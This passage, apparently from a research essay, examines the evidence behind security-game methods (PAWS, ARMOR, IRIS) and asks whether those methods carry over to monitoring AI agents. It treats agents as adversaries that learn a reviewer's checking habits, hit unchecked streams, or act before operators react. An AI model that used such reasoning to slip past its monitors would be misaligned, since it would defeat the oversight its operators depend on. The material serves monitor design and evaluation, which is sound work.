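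All four trials tested the predictions rather than the patrol plans. Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty in the predictions increases the detection of snares by an average of 30 per cent, but they calculated this by scoring two sets of plans with a formula that penalises uncertain predictions. One set had been designed to maximise that formula, so it was almost certain to score higher. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) mentions a field test in Malaysia in which rangers on patrols planned with the game model found several signs of people and animals. This shows that the routes went to places that people and animals used, but it doesn't show that the routes were better than ordinary patrols, because the test didn't compare them.

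In the first month of the Cambodian tests, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. The increase is impressive, but its cause is hard to determine because the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and the teams were visiting areas they had previously neglected. The comparison also relies on a historical average, which Xu and colleagues themselves criticise in an earlier test of PAWS, and no trial measured whether poaching declined.

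### Where the $100 million comes from

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* states that security games have saved the US government over 100 million dollars. It cites two papers, one by Farrow and von Winterfeldt and one by von Winterfeldt, Farrow and colleagues (2019). The second, in *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research*, puts the combined net benefit of ten research products at about 385 million dollars, with a plausible range from 54 to 877 million. Most of those products don't involve security games. In a breakdown by Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, a program that forecasts coastal flooding accounts for about two-thirds of the total, while the game-based ARMOR and PROTECT together account for only 64 million.

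The total for security games exceeds 100 million only if IRIS is included. *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022) gives a separate estimate for IRIS.

| Software | Cost (million dollars) | Median net benefit (million dollars) | What counts as a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 1.8 | 529.8 | Apparently, a modelled reduction in risk |
| PROTECT | 0.7 | 35.5 | Lower vulnerability at the same cost, including four future years |
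| ARMOR | 1.1 | 29.0 | Fewer staff for the same level of security |

The three estimates total 594 million dollars, so the figure of "over 100 million" is consistent with them. But only ARMOR's share is mainly savings in the ordinary sense. IRIS accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total, and its benefit appears to be the estimated value of making attacks less likely or less damaging.

ARMOR's share of the benefit provides little evidence about security. About 95 per cent of it is the difference between the cost of four police teams before ARMOR and the cost of two afterwards. The rest comes from extra seizures of drugs and weapons, with each gun valued at 1,000 dollars. Maya's calculation assigns no value to preventing an attack.

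The reduction from four teams to two is also hard to reconcile with the report by Taylor and colleagues that the police ran more checkpoints after ARMOR arrived. Both could be true if Maya was counting the staff the police would have needed to get the same protection without the software. In that case the saving never appeared in a budget, and like the comparison of three dog teams with six, it depends on the game model being right.

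CREATE both helped to develop these programs and evaluated them. In all 25 of its case studies, benefits exceeded costs. Maya notes that his selection was not representative, since Coast Guard staff had rated products partly on their chance of success. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues report that the analyses did well in peer review. The software is so cheap that it may have been worth buying even if the estimates are far too high. If the true benefit of IRIS were 1 per cent of the estimate, it would still be three times the cost.

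### Counting attacks that never happened

Serious attacks on an airport are rare, so an airport can go years without one whether or not its defences work. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and new patrols would halve that rate if they worked. Working patrols would raise the chance of a decade without an attack from 61 to 78 per cent. Someone who first gave the patrols a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that only to 56 per cent after ten years without an attack.

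Deterrence is harder still to observe, because an attacker who gives up usually leaves no record. Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring it would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without the patrols. Other measures are ambiguous. Arrests may rise because checkpoints have improved or because more people are carrying guns, and they may fall because the patrols deter offenders or fail to catch them.

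One remedy would be to compare arrests at checkpoints with arrests made in other ways. If only checkpoint arrests rose after ARMOR began, the new schedule would be a likely cause. But the police treat those figures as sensitive. Official reviews have the same difficulty. When GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the evidence for six aviation security measures, it had to leave the results of covert tests out of its public report.

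A controlled experiment could switch a security system on and off on different days, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Unannounced mock attacks at an airport could endanger the people playing the attackers. In *Security Applications* (2009), the developers of ARMOR and IRIS say that ideal experiments are often impossible and that laboratory studies omit important features of the real problem.

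Even if a method is proven to deter attackers, it might only move the harm elsewhere. If ARMOR led an attacker to choose another airport, Taylor and colleagues would count this as a success for Los Angeles, since the police there are responsible only for their own airport. The country might gain nothing. Similarly, a company that guards one stream of agent activity better than the others can count harm as prevented when it has only moved to another stream.

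### Should defenders estimate the probability of an attack?

Since direct evidence is scarce, defenders have to rely on models, and researchers disagree about which kind. *Probabilistic risk assessment*, which engineers developed for accidents, estimates how likely each event is and multiplies that by the damage it would cause. After 2001, US agencies applied it to terrorism, often by multiplying the threat (how likely an attack is), the vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and the consequence (how much damage it would cause).

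In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, criticised the use of this approach for bioterrorism. Its main objection was that terrorists adapt to defences, so a fixed probability misrepresents their choices. Louis Anthony Cox, as summarised by Taylor and colleagues, raised the related objections that the three numbers are subjective and that they depend on each other, because making one target less vulnerable can increase the threat to another.

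The stream example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that over the past year, 80 per cent of attacks hit stream 3, worth 20, while 10 per cent hit stream 1, worth 60, and 10 per cent hit stream 2, worth 30. A reviewer who trusts these figures always checks stream 3, because leaving it unchecked has the highest expected loss. If the pattern continues, the company loses an average of 9 per attack. But an attacker who notices the reviewer's habit will hit stream 1 and cause a loss of 60. If the reviewer instead uses the odds from the security game, checking stream 1 two-thirds of the time and stream 2 one-third, the average loss is 20 in both cases.

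Golany, Kaplan and colleagues found the same contrast in a more general model in 2009. A defender should concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary.

Brown and Cox argued in 2011 that even experts with perfectly calibrated probabilities can mislead, because the attacker may know things the experts don't. If there are ten possible ways past a monitor, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the experts are right that an attempt chosen at random succeeds one time in ten. But an attacker who can find out beforehand which ways work, if any, will succeed 65 per cent of the time.

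Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and others defended probabilistic methods in 2010 as a useful way to break a complicated attack into parts, though they thought no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism. A defender can also make the probabilities depend on the defences, as adversarial risk analysis does. In the stream example, always checking stream 3 is the better plan if the chance that the attacker adapts is below about 22 per cent. A planner who chooses the game's odds is therefore, in effect, judging that chance to be higher.

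Worst-case models rank attacks by damage alone, so a defender may spend heavily on preventing one that nobody is likely to attempt. The defender must also supply a loss measure and an attack budget, and often has to guess both. Changing either guess can change which of the four monitors the company should harden.

It is especially hard to do without probabilities when deciding how much to spend. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, weigh air marshals against other measures, including an extra barrier for the cockpit door, by comparing the cost of each with the losses it would prevent. They take account of all the other layers of security, since a measure adds little if another would have stopped the same attack. In its simplest form, this method finds a measure worthwhile if

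annual probability of attack × loss × share of the loss prevented > annual cost

If a new monitor costs 100,000 dollars a year and would prevent half of a 10-million-dollar loss, the company should buy it if the annual probability of that attack is above 2 per cent. The company only needs to judge whether the probability is above that threshold, not estimate it exactly. This calculation treats the probability as fixed, so it ignores attacks that the monitor would deter or divert to another target. A worst-case model is better suited to deciding where to put the monitor.

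### Does the evidence carry over to AI monitoring?

Success at an airport supports the same methods in AI monitoring only where the two settings are alike. Five conditions matter most.

| Condition | Airports, ports and parks | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Countable targets | Holds: terminals, flights, map squares | Holds for monitors and work streams, but not for kinds of harmful behaviour |
| Stable layout | Mostly holds | Often fails, because models, tools and permissions change; nobody seems to have measured how quickly the plans go out of date |
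| Known losses | Expert estimates | Holds for some direct losses, such as payments; otherwise mostly guesses |
| Observable outcomes | Poor for attacks, better for snares | Good for planted events; unmeasured for real attacks that no one noticed |
| Attacker no faster than the defender | Often holds, because attacks take preparation | Fails for single actions; unmeasured for changes of strategy |

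The first condition holds well enough to model the oversight system itself, because a company can list its monitors, record stores and reviewers. But it can't list every kind of harmful behaviour, so the method is better justified for choosing which monitor to harden than for dividing reviewers among types of misbehaviour.

A changing layout most affects plans based on behaviour learned from past records. Xu and colleagues had up to 18 years of records for each park but trained their models on only three, because older records predicted new poaching less well. If poaching records stay useful for three years, records of agents that get new tools every few months may stay useful for only weeks. The odds of checking each stream are less affected because they depend only on what the streams are worth and how many reviewers there are, and the company can recalculate them in seconds when either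 changes.

Reacting faster won't help an agent avoid a random check that the company has already drawn in secret for that day, even if the agent can finish a harmful action in a second. Speed does undermine the last stage of the defender-attacker-operator model, because an agent can do harm before the operator has moved a stream to another monitor. It also affects how often defenders need to update their predictions. Xu and colleagues update theirs every two or three months, which may be often enough for poachers, but copies of an agent could try thousands of variations in that time.

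AI monitoring could be easier to evaluate than airport security, but only if people can observe the outcomes. Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with fraud detection, where people can often establish afterwards which alerts were right, attacks are frequent enough to provide data, and a company can try several methods on the same live transactions. Much of this applies to AI agents whose actions leave complete records. But a run that raises no alert may still be harmful, just as poachers may be active in a square where rangers found no snares. Only 0.36 per cent of entries in the Cambodian records showed any poaching, and rangers had probably missed snares in some of the others.

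A company could also run the experiment that Taylor and colleagues thought impractical at an airport. It could randomly assign planted events to two checking policies, such as one that checks with equal odds and one that uses odds from a security game, without leaving any stream unwatched. It would need nearly 400 events under each policy to distinguish a detection rate of 50 per cent from one of 40 per cent. But planted events don't react to the checks, so a second stage would need a red team that studies each policy before choosing where to attack. No published study appears to have made this comparison on a live AI monitoring system.
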